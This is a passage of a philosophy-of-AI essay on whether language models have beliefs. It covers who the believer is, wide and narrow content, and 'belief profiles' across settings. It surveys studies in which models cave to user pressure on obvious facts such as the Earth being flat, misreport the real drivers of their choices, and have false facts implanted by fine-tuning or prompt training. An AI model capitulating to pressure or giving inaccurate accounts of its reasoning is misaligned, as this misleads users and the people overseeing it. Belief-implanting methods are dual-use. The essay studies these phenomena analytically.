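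If models often have only some of these dispositions, we may want a different word for what they have. Schwitzgebel uses "belief\*" for a substitute notion of this kind, and Chalmers uses "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that $p$ if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes $p$, whether or not it has beliefs in the ordinary sense. Lehigh University's announcement of Chalmers's Selfridge Lecture describes the language models we talk to as "at least quasi-agents". Such terms avoid a good deal of unproductive argument, but they don't help with unstable behaviour. If a system alternates from day to day between saying $p$ and saying not-$p$, it is as hard to tell what it quasi-believes as what it believes.

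The two families may address different questions. In *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Curry (2021) distinguishes the beliefs people attribute to one another in everyday life from the internal states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. He argues that a person can have either without the other, and that interpretivism is attractive only as an account of the everyday kind. If the same is true of models, an engineer can use everyday attributions to predict what an agent will do next, but needs something like $w$ to check whether it is lying.

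### The objection from prediction

Murray Shanahan argues that a "bare-bones" language model, meaning the network by itself, doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". When someone asks it who first walked on the Moon, he says, they are really asking which words are likely to come next in text of that kind. "Neil Armstrong" is the right answer to both questions, but knowing that those words are likely to come next isn't the same as knowing who first walked on the Moon.

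Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a network could track the truth because doing so helps it predict text, just as it might keep track of cats to predict sentences about cats. That seems right, but it shows only that a network's states could be accurate, and an accurate state might still not be a belief.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn this gap into a better objection. Someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if she is really an accountant. If she *believes* it, she has, even if the belief does wonders for her confidence. So a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. The objection to belief in a model trained only to predict text then runs:

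1. A belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth.
2. The internal states of such a model are there to help it capture the patterns in its training text.
3. So a false state that helps with this is doing what it is supposed to do.
4. So none of these states is a belief.

The argument is compatible with the model having an accurate picture of the world. But if a simpler, false picture had predicted the text better, that picture would have been better for the model to have.

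Hofweber and colleagues think the argument has force against models that have only been through this first stage of training, but fails for many of the models people use. Developers fine-tune these models partly by rewarding truthful answers, which can give internal states the new function of being true. A camera might do the same, as might training text that someone chose because it was true, though not text that just happened to be true. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe rather than the truth itself, and that a camera shows only how things look, but they point out that similar doubts arise about human perception.

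The second premise may have an implausible consequence for human beliefs. Evolution didn't select for true beliefs as such either, so by the same reasoning a false belief that helped our ancestors have children was working properly. Most people would say that evolution gave us belief-forming abilities whose function is to get things right. But then training on text prediction could have given a network parts with that function too, and fine-tuning wouldn't be necessary. A defender of the argument has to explain why the two cases differ.

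### Norms of coherence and degrees of belief

Hofweber and colleagues call something *arational* if the norms of rationality don't apply to it, as with a toaster, and *irrational* if it falls short of norms that do apply. They consider a model trained only to predict text to be arational. Text on the internet is full of contradictions, so a model that captures its patterns shouldn't be consistent. People have to be consistent because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. Fine-tuning a model for truthfulness gives it a similar aim, so the norms then apply to it too.

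Some of these norms concern credences. A model assigns probabilities to tokens and not to propositions, so Hofweber and colleagues propose asking it "Is it the case that $p$?" and adding up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, $as(p)$, and of all the ways of disagreeing, $ds(p)$. The model's credence in $p$ is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54, other forms of agreement 0.06, "no" 0.10 and other forms of disagreement 0.05. The remaining 0.25 goes to replies such as "I can't comment on that", which the formula ignores. The model's credence in $p$ is then 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. Using only "yes" and "no" would give about 0.84. The formula also leaves out replies like "I'm quite sure that $p$", so that it can be used to check whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credences.

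With credences defined, they can apply an argument from James Joyce that credences should obey the laws of probability. If the aim is truth, a set of credences is better the closer it is to the truth, and a common measure of the distance is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors. If a model has credence 0.6 in $p$ and also 0.6 in not-$p$, its score is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$, whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 in each would have been closer to the truth, with a score of 0.50 either way. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there is another set that is closer to the truth whatever the world is like.

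The definition measures what Hofweber and colleagues call *revealed* belief, and they accept that it wouldn't work for a model that lies. The result also depends on the text before the question. If "Is it the case that the Sun orbits the Earth?" comes in the middle of a story about a medieval astronomer, a high probability of "yes" may reflect the astronomer's belief rather than the model's. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street think it plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but warn that the methods researchers use may not succeed in measuring them.

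Even when the norms apply, it is hard to tell whether a model violates them. A model that contradicts itself may be irrational, or it may be faithfully reproducing its training text. Hofweber and some of his colleagues therefore trained a new model on partly artificial text whose consistency they controlled. Its probabilities tracked how inconsistent the text was, but when they edited its beliefs, the results fell far short of what an ideal reasoner would conclude.

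The philosopher Grace Helton argues for another norm, that one ought to give up a belief when the evidence against it is strong enough. She also argues that one can't be obliged to do what one is unable to do, so a state that no evidence could change isn't a belief. Since a model's weights don't change in use, this seems to rule out belief. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model does respond to evidence within a conversation. They cite a study by Xie and colleagues in which GPT-2, given a series of examples, improved much as a good statistical reasoner would. They allow that Helton's argument may still show that the weights store only unchanging representations, not beliefs. If so, a conversation may involve beliefs even though the weights it runs on contain none.

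### Weights, conversations and characters

The weights have no behaviour of their own. The same weights can produce a sermon for one user and mockery of it for another, and each conversation is more coherent on its own than the two are together. Interpretationists therefore have a reason to look for the believer in the individual conversation rather than in the weights. Treating the weights as the believer is still reasonable for those who want to know what facts training stored.

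An instance doesn't have to stay on one machine. A company's software may send a user's first message to a server in Ohio and the second to one in Dublin, along with the conversation so far. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a Simons Foundation talk abstract, Chalmers says that what we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory, not as an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He compares this with the TV series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that cuts off their memories of work from the rest of their lives, so that one brain supports two threads of memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart. Many computers may take turns keeping track of its contents, but the customer can still rely on it as a single cart.

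Congdon (2025) complains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this approach attends to the mechanics and avoids the more interesting problems, especially how to account for experience. The complaint is fair if the question is whether anyone is there to talk to. But the mechanics matter for correcting a false belief, because that requires knowing how far the belief extends.

The believer might also be the character that a model plays. Shanahan describes a chatbot as playing a role, which lets us say what the character believes without saying that the network believes it. When a model plays a medieval astronomer, the character believes that the Sun orbits the Earth. The model instance has to keep track of the character's belief, and it may also represent that the Earth orbits the Sun, in case the user steps out of the story.

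Shanahan's best example is a game of twenty questions. The model writes that it has thought of an object, answers questions about it, and names one when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. The character the model plays is supposed to have had an object in mind all along, but no internal state of the network specified which object it was, so no state carried the character's supposed belief about it. A model that writes private notes before it replies could avoid this by writing down the object at the start.

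Jonathan Birch thinks that characters exist only in the user's imagination. According to Keeling and Street (2026), who argue against him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, his reason is that several models may contribute to one character within a single conversation, so nothing with a continuous mental life corresponds to it. The shopping cart example is a good reply to part of this argument. When a process is spread over several machines, the result can still be one thing, so long as each machine takes up exactly where the last one stopped. The reply is weaker if the company switches to a different model halfway through, because the new weights may treat the same conversation differently. The twenty questions example is a bigger problem for characters than either case, because even a single model on a single machine can leave the object unsettled.

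Finally, the believer could be the whole product, including its search tools, saved notes and records of past conversations. In a 1998 paper, Andy Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, as other people would try to recall it. They argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks, because he always carries the notebook and trusts what he has written in it. By this standard, a file that an assistant reads before every reply could be part of the believer, but a web page it might find in a search could not.

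### Where the believer ends

Each of these choices puts the boundary between a system and its environment in a different place. Moving the boundary can therefore turn wide content into narrow content.

Two law firms might use the same model, with one system prompt giving the firm's office address as 12 Mill Lane and the other giving 40 Harbour Street. A client of each firm asks where the office is. If the believer is the weights, the two firms have exact duplicates of it, so the belief is wide, because only something outside the believer can explain why it takes the office to be in Mill Lane in one case and Harbour Street in the other. If the believer is the instance, which includes the prompt, the two believers aren't duplicates. Any duplicate of the first would also have Mill Lane in its prompt, so the difference in addresses doesn't show that the belief is wide.

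Now suppose the address is in a file that the assistant opens only when a client asks about directions. Before anyone asks, the instances at the two firms could be duplicates. If we treat the file as Clark and Chalmers treat Otto's notebook, the first firm's instance already believes that the office is in Mill Lane. This belief is wide for the instance but narrow for the product, which includes the file.

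| Believer | What is inside it | Address in the system prompt | Address in an unopened file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The trained numbers | Wide | Wide |
| The instance | The weights and the text so far | Narrow | Wide |
| The product | The weights, the text and the saved files | Narrow | Narrow |

The belief's content is narrow only in a qualified sense, because the larger boundary includes the words of the address but not the street. Many towns have a Mill Lane, and two firms in different towns could have identical prompts and files. Which street the belief is about would still depend on where the firm was, as Putnam's argument implies.

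Moving down the table never makes a content wider, for a simple reason. Write $x \sim_W y$ if two systems have the same weights, $x \sim_I y$ if they also have the same text, and $x \sim_P y$ if they have the same files as well. Then

$$x \sim_P y \;\Rightarrow\; x \sim_I y \;\Rightarrow\; x \sim_W y$$

If all systems with the same weights share a content, so do those that also have the same text. But systems with the same weights and text can share a content that other systems with those weights lack, as the two law firms show.

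Characters don't fit into this sequence. A company might replace its assistant's model but keep the assistant's name and personality, and the same character would then have different weights. The test for narrow content requires us to say what makes two characters duplicates, but it isn't clear what a character's internal properties are. The astronomer's might include only what the story has established. In that case the astronomer has no view on anything the story leaves open, even if the network would give a confident answer.

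The dairy manager changed a system prompt, got a different answer and concluded that externalism was true. He was thinking of the instance, and for the instance he was wrong. If he had meant the weights, he would have been right that the content depended on the surroundings, but he would still have had no argument against internalists like Segal, who would deny that the weights are the thinker.

The choice also affects what counts as a change of mind. Suppose a model calls a medicine safe under one system prompt and dangerous under another. If the weights are the believer, there is one believer whose beliefs vary with context. If each instance is a believer, the two instances disagree and neither has changed its mind.

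## How far a model's apparent beliefs change between settings

A model that calls a medicine safe at the start of a conversation and dangerous twenty messages later may have changed its mind. It may also be telling the user what they want to hear, or playing a character who distrusts doctors. Or it may never have had a settled view, so almost any change in the text could have reversed its answer. These four explanations lead to different predictions about what else the model will do.

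| Explanation | What we should expect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The belief changed | The new view also affects tasks that don't mention the question | Set such tasks, and look for a matching change in the internal states that guide them |
| The model said what it didn't believe | Its answers change, but the states that guide its other decisions don't | Compare its answers with its actions and its internal states |
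| The model played a character | The old answer returns when the role ends | End the role and ask again |
| It had no settled belief | Its answers vary even when nothing relevant has changed | Ask many times, in different words and in fresh conversations |

### Words and actions

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them debate or read, and then asked again. In some experiments, the question was a moral dilemma or a request that might be unsafe to answer, and the model debated it with another model. In others, the question came from a political survey, and the model read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors. The researchers used two signs of belief: the side the model took when asked, and its behaviour in a practical task where each available action implied a stance, as choosing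 a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each sign changed.

| Model | Stated view, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated view, after reading | Behaviour, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
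| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

When one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds, GPT-5's stated views changed even more often, in up to 72.7% of cases. Web research had a smaller effect on models' stated views, between 1.7% and 10.8%.

The paper's abstract says that the changes in behaviour align with the changes in stated views, but the main text calls the two partly misaligned. The rates alone don't show which description is right. If GPT-5 changed its stated view on 54.7% of the questions and its behaviour on 40.6% of the same questions, it may not have changed both on any question. To find out whether one change of belief caused both, we would have to count the questions on which they changed together. Also, a model that first refuses a possibly unsafe request and later grants it may have changed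 only its willingness to help.

The models' stated views tended to change in the first few rounds of persuasion, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The models might have agreed out of politeness at first and been persuaded later. It might also be that repeated concessions earlier in the conversation made further ones more likely, whatever the model believed.

An experiment by Geng and colleagues bears on whether the arguments in the texts persuaded the models that read them. The researchers blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question. With the full conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of the cases examined, and it still did so in 83–90% when 10 to 200 of these sentences were missing. The results for progressive texts were less regular. If an argument about gun control had persuaded Grok 4, removing that argument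 should have reduced the effect. Grok 4 may instead have picked up the general outlook of the text, which is closer to playing a character. But the researchers selected sentences by similarity of topic, so they may have left in other passages that supported the same conclusion.

A model's actions may not reveal its beliefs any better than its answers do, but we can at least check whether it gives the real reason for an action. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four fairly small models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B) choose between pairs of options. In one version the options were drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to pick the drug that would be best for patients over five years, then name the attribute that had mattered most to its choice.

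Freedman and Toni worked out from hundreds of earlier choices how much weight each model gave to each attribute. If $p$ is the probability that the model picks the first option, their formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

where $d_f$ is how many levels better the first option is on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose that efficacy has weight 1.0 and safety 0.8. If the first drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.0 to the total and safety contributes 1.6. Safety is then what drives the choice, even though efficacy has the greater weight.

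The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute a model named matched the formula's top attribute only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches were near ties. The model's answer and the formula disagreed in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the top two attributes' contributions were closest, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the clearest winner. To test which better explained the models' choices, the researchers took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one attribute from the descriptions of both options. Removing the formula's top attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named.

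This is good evidence that models often misreport what drives their choices, but the false reports may not be lies. The models named a reason after choosing, so they may have produced a plausible one, as people sometimes do. To show that a model said something it didn't believe, we would need evidence that it represented the real reason while naming another, but Freedman and Toni studied only the models' outputs.

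Freedman and Toni tested whether the choices were stable. Each problem came in four versions that differed only in the order of the options and attributes, and each model answered every version three times. Two answers to the same problem agreed on the choice 73.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and on the most important attribute 62.4% of the time. Answers therefore vary a good deal even without persuasion, and some of the changes that Geng and colleagues found could be of this kind. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have at most a weak form of belief, confined to the task at hand.

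### Pressure on obvious facts

Changing one's mind about a moral dilemma after a debate is often reasonable, so Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose five claims that people would be very unlikely to give up during a chat: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They define a *core belief* as one that many other beliefs depend on, and they expect someone who has one to keep it even when she can't answer an argument against it.

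In the researchers' conversations, the user offers no evidence against the claim. He says the model is only repeating its training data, asks it to trust him as a friend, criticises its way of arguing, and uses its earlier concessions against it. The researchers tried this on eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and on eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They got every model to give way on at least some of the claims.

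A model counted as giving way if it asserted the falsehood or merely suspended judgment in at least one of five attempts. The results therefore show that models can give way under this pressure, but not how often they do. Sokol and colleagues also did not put the same pressure on less important claims, so a model might still give way less readily on the Earth's shape than on the date of a minor battle.

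Their results are also weak evidence that any belief changed. One of their prompts tells the model to state the falsehood "plainly as our shared ground", and a model that complies may just be following an instruction. They excluded answers that the model labelled as hypothetical, but accept that it could be pretending without saying so. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and described ships fading into the distance instead of sinking below the horizon, but a novelist could write the same description without believing it. Giving the model an ordinary task in the same conversation would be more informative. If a model has just agreed that 2 + 2 = 5 but still adds up a restaurant bill correctly, it probably doesn't believe what it said.

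Sokol and colleagues suggest another test for future work, which is to check whether the internal representation of the claim changes when the model gives way. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, measured this kind of change in different conversations. They trained a linear probe on the model Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. To make the probe track facts rather than just the answer the model was supposed to give, they included training examples in which the user had declared it "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers.

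They then placed the questions at various points in longer conversations and calculated

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the non-factual one. The margin is positive when the factual answers score higher overall and negative when the non-factual ones do.

In one conversation, a chatbot explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. By the end, the margin for questions about chakras had become negative, while the margin for basic science stayed positive. The model's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts. A conversation about the model's consciousness had a similar effect on questions about that topic, although the right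 answers to those are more open to dispute.

Simple insincerity is a poor explanation, because the probe should have detected it if the model had been saying things that it internally marked as false. Lampinen and colleagues, who include Murray Shanahan, prefer to explain the results as role play rather than a change of belief. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each part, and it would be very strange for beliefs to reverse with every change of speaker. The margin changed much less after a science-fiction story that the user had asked for, where the pretence was explicit. When they extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the chatbot criticised its own earlier answers, the margin moved part of the way back but stayed negative.

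Like the truth probes that a false premise can sway, this probe may have found a direction for what is *true according to the current speaker*. If so, the model might still represent the truth about chakras somewhere else. To find out, researchers could look for a second direction that keeps tracking the facts during role play, and test whether the model uses it when the user asks for practical help. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after the answer, so they couldn't directly test whether the direction helped produce that answer. In a separate experiment, they pushed the activations before the answer towards "yes". This worked as intended on chakra questions asked without a prior conversation, but had the opposite effect after the conversation about chakras.

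### Implanted facts

A model's apparent change of belief is more convincing when researchers produce it by altering the weights, because there is no user the model might be trying to please. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible news items, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: asserting the fact in a persuasive system prompt, editing the weights directly, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 generated documents that took the fact for granted.

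They then set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models generally used their false facts in such tasks, except for the most absurd ones, while direct editing worked poorly. But when the researchers told the models to ignore what they had been taught and reason from first principles, or had another model argue with them for four turns, the prompted models often gave up the falsehood, whereas the fine-tuned ones usually defended it. This suggests that prompting had mostly made the models go along with a claim, while fine-tuning had given them something more like a belief.

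An ordinary truth probe would have missed this difference, since it tended to classify the falsehoods as true under both methods. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the probe to separate truths from falsehoods, including implanted ones, across 59 subjects and tested it on a sixtieth subject. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed those about plausible recent events that had been implanted by fine-tuning. But the probe had partly learned to detect how normal a statement seemed, so it may have flagged some claims for seeming odd even though the model believed them. It also relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have been supposing some of the implanted claims rather than believing them.

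The model trained on the false law of gravity is the hardest to classify. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It had no obvious reason to lie in either task. It may have treated the physics problems as set in the world of its training documents, or it may have had only some of the dispositions that go with believing the law, which Schwitzgebel would call an in-between belief. One could test the first possibility by stating that the problem concerns a real satellite whose orbit has been measured.

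Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make prompted facts behave more like fine-tuned ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by the relevant fact inside a special tag, so that the model would treat any fact inside the tag as something it already knew. They counted a reply as a sign of belief only if the model used the fact and never cited the prompt as its source. Before this training, the model met that standard 9% of the time on simple questions. It often went along with the fact but nearly always cited the prompt. After training on 100 facts, the rate for facts it had never seen was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%.

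When a model uses a fact from its prompt without citing the prompt, that is a reasonable sign that it believes the fact, unless it was trained not to cite the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger went on to train models this way, rewarding them for using the fact without mentioning the tag that contained it. They warn that the models might have learned not to mention the tag without believing the fact any more than before. They therefore also translated the models' activations into the words those activations make more likely, and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. When the tag contained a false fact, these words came up often in the original model, but in the trained models they came up no more often than they did for a true fact.

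The trained models still gave in to a sceptical user more often than models fine-tuned on a single fact. This shows that a lack of internal doubt is different from resistance to challenge, so each needs its own test. It doesn't show that the models were pretending, since people also give up sincere beliefs when someone tells them to check. When the implanted facts were about the model's own situation, Sutradhar and Roger measured only its behaviour, and they don't claim that the model believed those facts.

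### Newer and larger models

Most of these experiments used models from 2025. Sokol and colleagues made the most direct comparison between generations. The October 2025 models typically gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Some of the February 2026 models rejected those appeals and pointed out contradictions in the user's demands. They gave way only after the user argued that they couldn't know anything or criticized their style of arguing in detail. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe efforts to make their models less inclined to flatter users, which may explain the difference. The newer models don't necessarily have firmer beliefs, because a model can learn to resist a familiar kind of pressure without becoming surer of the facts. Sokol and colleagues suggest testing whether the resistance extends to new kinds of pressure and to claims that developers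 haven't specifically protected.

Apparent beliefs can change more in larger models than in smaller ones. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated their experiments on smaller versions of Gemma 3, the truth direction reversed less strongly in the 12-billion-parameter model and hardly changed in the 4-billion-parameter one. The smallest model may just have been worse at following the conversation. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on documents implants false facts more effectively in larger models.

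Giving models time to reason has mixed effects. In Freedman and Toni's experiments, it improved the match between the reasons the models gave and those the formula inferred by 5 to 20 percentage points for both GPT-5 models and Qwen3. The match became worse for Ministral, but its reasoning version was a separately trained model. Reasoning did little to make models abandon implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues taught Qwen3-32B the false baking temperature of 450°F and told it to think critically about whether its knowledge was reliable. In one transcript, the model recalled that people commonly recommend 350°F, considered both temperatures, and chose 450°F.

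## Ways to state what a model believes across settings

Researchers trained a Llama model on a false law of gravity. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when they told it to criticise a text. Whether the model believes the law depends on the setting, so a simple yes or no doesn't describe this well.

Lewis's well-known format for belief reports doesn't include the believer's setting. As Chalmers notes, Lewis suggested recording that Karl believes, to a certain degree and at a certain time, the proposition that a sentence expresses in a certain context. This context helps determine what the sentence means, such as who "he" is, and doesn't describe Karl's situation. The time is enough to identify Karl's situation, because he is in only one at any moment. A language model can be in thousands of deployment settings at once, so a report of what it believes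 also needs to specify the setting.

### A gardening assistant

Suppose that a gardening company uses a language model, M, to advise customers and plan their planting. The example and all its figures are invented. The company has measured M's confidence in three claims:

- $p_1$: Tomato plants need light.
- $p_2$: The phase of the moon makes no difference to how well seeds grow.
- $p_3$: Coffee grounds keep slugs away.

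It did this in four settings. M answered a plain question, worked as an agent with tools for ordering seed and choosing sowing dates, played an old gardener who sows by the moon, and replied at the end of a long argument with a customer who also sows by the moon.

| | Plain question | Agent with tools | Role play | Long argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | .98 | .97 | .95 | .96 |
| $p_2$ | .90 | .85 | .20 | .30 |
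| $p_3$ | .60 | .50 | .40 | .70 |

The company counts confidence of .8 or more as belief. Let $c_d(p)$ be M's confidence in $p$ in setting $d$.

The simplest report is that M believes $p$, or $B(M,p)$. It predicts that M will answer and act as if $p$ is true wherever $p$ matters. This works for $p_1$, where the setting makes almost no difference. If the company reported that M believes $p_2$, it would rightly expect M to give sensible sowing dates, but wrongly expect M to keep asserting $p_2$ to the customer who sows by the moon.

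A report *relative to a setting* is safer. M believes $p$ in setting $d$ if and only if

$$c_d(p) \geq .8$$

so M believes $p_2$ when it plans a garden but not when it plays the old gardener. Such a report makes no prediction about any other setting. It should also mention whether the evidence comes from answers or from actions.

In the table, the long argument lowers M's confidence in $p_2$ by .60. Geng and colleagues define changes in how often a model gives each response, which isn't quite the same as changes in its confidence. If M says yes in six out of ten attempts, it might have confidence .6 every time, or it might be sure every time but reach different answers.

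### The whole profile

A whole row of the table gives M's belief profile for one claim:

$$d \mapsto c_d(p)$$

This is the most informative kind of report, and it predicts M's behaviour in every setting it covers. But it can be very long, because a real company's settings include every combination of prompt, tools and documents that its customers might use.

People have something like belief profiles too. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) argue that to explain what someone does, we need to know both what information they have and when they can access it. For example, someone may fail to solve a word puzzle even though they know the word that solves it. In the published version, Elga and Rayo therefore represent a state of mind as an *access table*, a function from purposes to batches of information.

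In a later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo use a family of credence functions, each tied to a condition under which a person makes a choice. This allows for people who haven't worked out everything that follows from what they know. *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) mentions a case in which Watson should obviously look at a note, but standard decision theory implies otherwise because it doesn't allow for such people.

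M's profile for $p_2$ has the same form, but limited access explains it poorly. Someone who can't recall whether the moon affects seeds should be unsure. But M's confidence in $p_2$ is .20 in role play, so if this figure measures belief, M is fairly confident that the moon *does* affect seeds.

### Cores and averages

The company may want a single verdict that covers many settings. One option is to report the *stable core*, which consists of the claims that M believes in every setting in a stated class $D$. A claim is in the core if and only if

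$$\min_{d \in D} c_d(p) \geq .8$$

The other option is to give each setting a weight $w_d$, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the average:

$$\bar{c}(p) = \sum_{d \in D} w_d\, c_d(p)$$

A claim in the core should hold even in the least favourable setting in $D$. An average instead predicts how M will do over many conversations, if its weights match how often each setting comes up. Suppose 70% of M's work is answering plain questions, 20% is planning gardens, 5% is role play and 5% is long arguments.

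| | In the core? | Average, equal weights | Average, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | Yes | .965 | .9755 |
| $p_2$ | No | .5625 | .825 |
| $p_3$ | No | .55 | .575 |

Only $p_1$ is in the core. With equal weights, $p_2$ falls well short of the threshold. Weighted by use, its average is

$$(.70 \times .90) + (.20 \times .85) + (.05 \times .20) + (.05 \times .30) = .825$$

and it passes. M is exactly the same in both calculations, so "M believes $p_2$" isn't a complete report until the company adds which settings it has in mind and how much each one counts.

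A setting may deserve more or less weight than its frequency suggests. For example, if the 5% of conversations in which customers argue with M mostly involve commercial growers, bad advice in those conversations could do more damage than bad advice in all the rest.

Averages can also hide important differences. With equal weights, $p_2$ and $p_3$ have almost the same average, but M is unsure about slugs in most settings, whereas its view about the moon changes from one setting to another. More evidence about slugs might resolve M's uncertainty, but more evidence about the moon wouldn't obviously make its view more stable, because M already gives the right answer to a plain question.

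The core has a different weakness. Suppose M has confidence .85 in each of two unrelated claims in every setting. Both are in the core, but M's confidence that both are true should be only $.85 \times .85$, or about .72. So the company can't take two claims from its list and report that M believes that both are true.

The class of settings matters as much as the weights. If the company leaves out role play and long arguments, $p_2$ joins the core. Adding settings can only remove claims from the core, and if $D$ includes every possible prompt, there may be nothing left, since some prompts tell the model to say something false. The company can reasonably exclude those prompts, but it needs a rule it can apply before seeing M's answers, such as leaving out any conversation in which the user asked for fiction. Otherwise it could exclude every setting in which M gave the wrong answer and report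 that M's beliefs were perfectly stable.

### Reports about instances and characters

Instead of excluding role play, the company could treat the .20 as the confidence of the old gardener whom M plays. If $\chi$ is the character, the report is

$$c_\chi(p_2) = .20$$

and it predicts what the gardener will say for as long as the role lasts. It doesn't predict which dates M will choose when it plans a real garden. But taking this figure out of M's profile doesn't make M's belief stable. The equal-weight average for the other three settings is about .68, because the long argument still brings it down.

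The figure for the long argument might be better assigned to $i$, the instance that had the argument. Then $c_i(p_2) = .30$ predicts what $i$ will do in the rest of the conversation, and the company can still report that M believes $p_2$ at the start of a new conversation.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure how much instances differ. The researchers gave a model a question with an unknown answer, such as how likely it is that a certain player is the werewolf in the party game Werewolf. They sampled five separate pieces of reasoning, and then asked for a probability several times after each one. The measure is the fraction of the variation in these probabilities that comes from differences between the pieces of reasoning:

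$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}$$

For instance, if half the pieces of reasoning lead to answers around .3 and half to answers around .7, the variance between them is .04. If answers that follow the same reasoning have a variance of .01, the ICC is .8. A report about the model in general would miss most of what determines its answers, so it would be better to describe each instance separately. If the ICC were close to 0, the differences between answers would be mostly noise, and treating each instance as having its own view would add little.

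### Is a belief profile a content?

A content determines when a state is true. M's profile for $p_2$ is the list .90, .85, .20, .30, and nothing about the world could make this list true. If the company had measured M's confidence wrongly, its report would be false, but that wouldn't mean M had made a mistake.

The diagonal proposition was an attempt to solve the same problem for context functions, but the method doesn't work for profiles. Assuming that the moon makes no difference to seeds, M has a true belief in the plain and planning settings, a false one in role play, and none after the long argument, where its confidence is below .8 either way. So the diagonal picks out the plain and planning settings. This is useful information about where M is reliable, but it isn't something M believes.

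Stalnaker's objection that functions of this kind are too easy to come by also applies here. Suppose the company secretly sends plain questions to one network, planning tasks to a second, role play to a third, and arguments to a fourth. The service as a whole still has a profile for $p_2$, and its figures could match M's exactly, even though no single thing has a view about the moon that varies with the setting.

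### One state behind the profile

A defender of profiles could reply that M's profile is more than a list of dispositions if one internal state explains it, as a bag's mass explains what it would weigh in different places. We could write this as

$$c_d(p) = g(z_p, d)$$

where $z_p$ is a state that M carries from one setting to another and $g$ describes how M uses it in each. But this is also too easy to satisfy unless we limit what can count as $z_p$. M's weights, taken all together, explain its confidence in everything. The reply needs a more specific state, one that a researcher could change without changing most of M's other views.

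Suppose researchers find such a state and weaken it until M's confidence in $p_2$ on a plain question falls from .90 to .40. If the same state guides M's planning, M's confidence when planning should fall from .85 to a similar level. If it stays at .85, the two figures have different causes, even though they were almost the same at first. Role play is a harder case, since M could use the state to work out what the old gardener would deny, or it could ignore the state.

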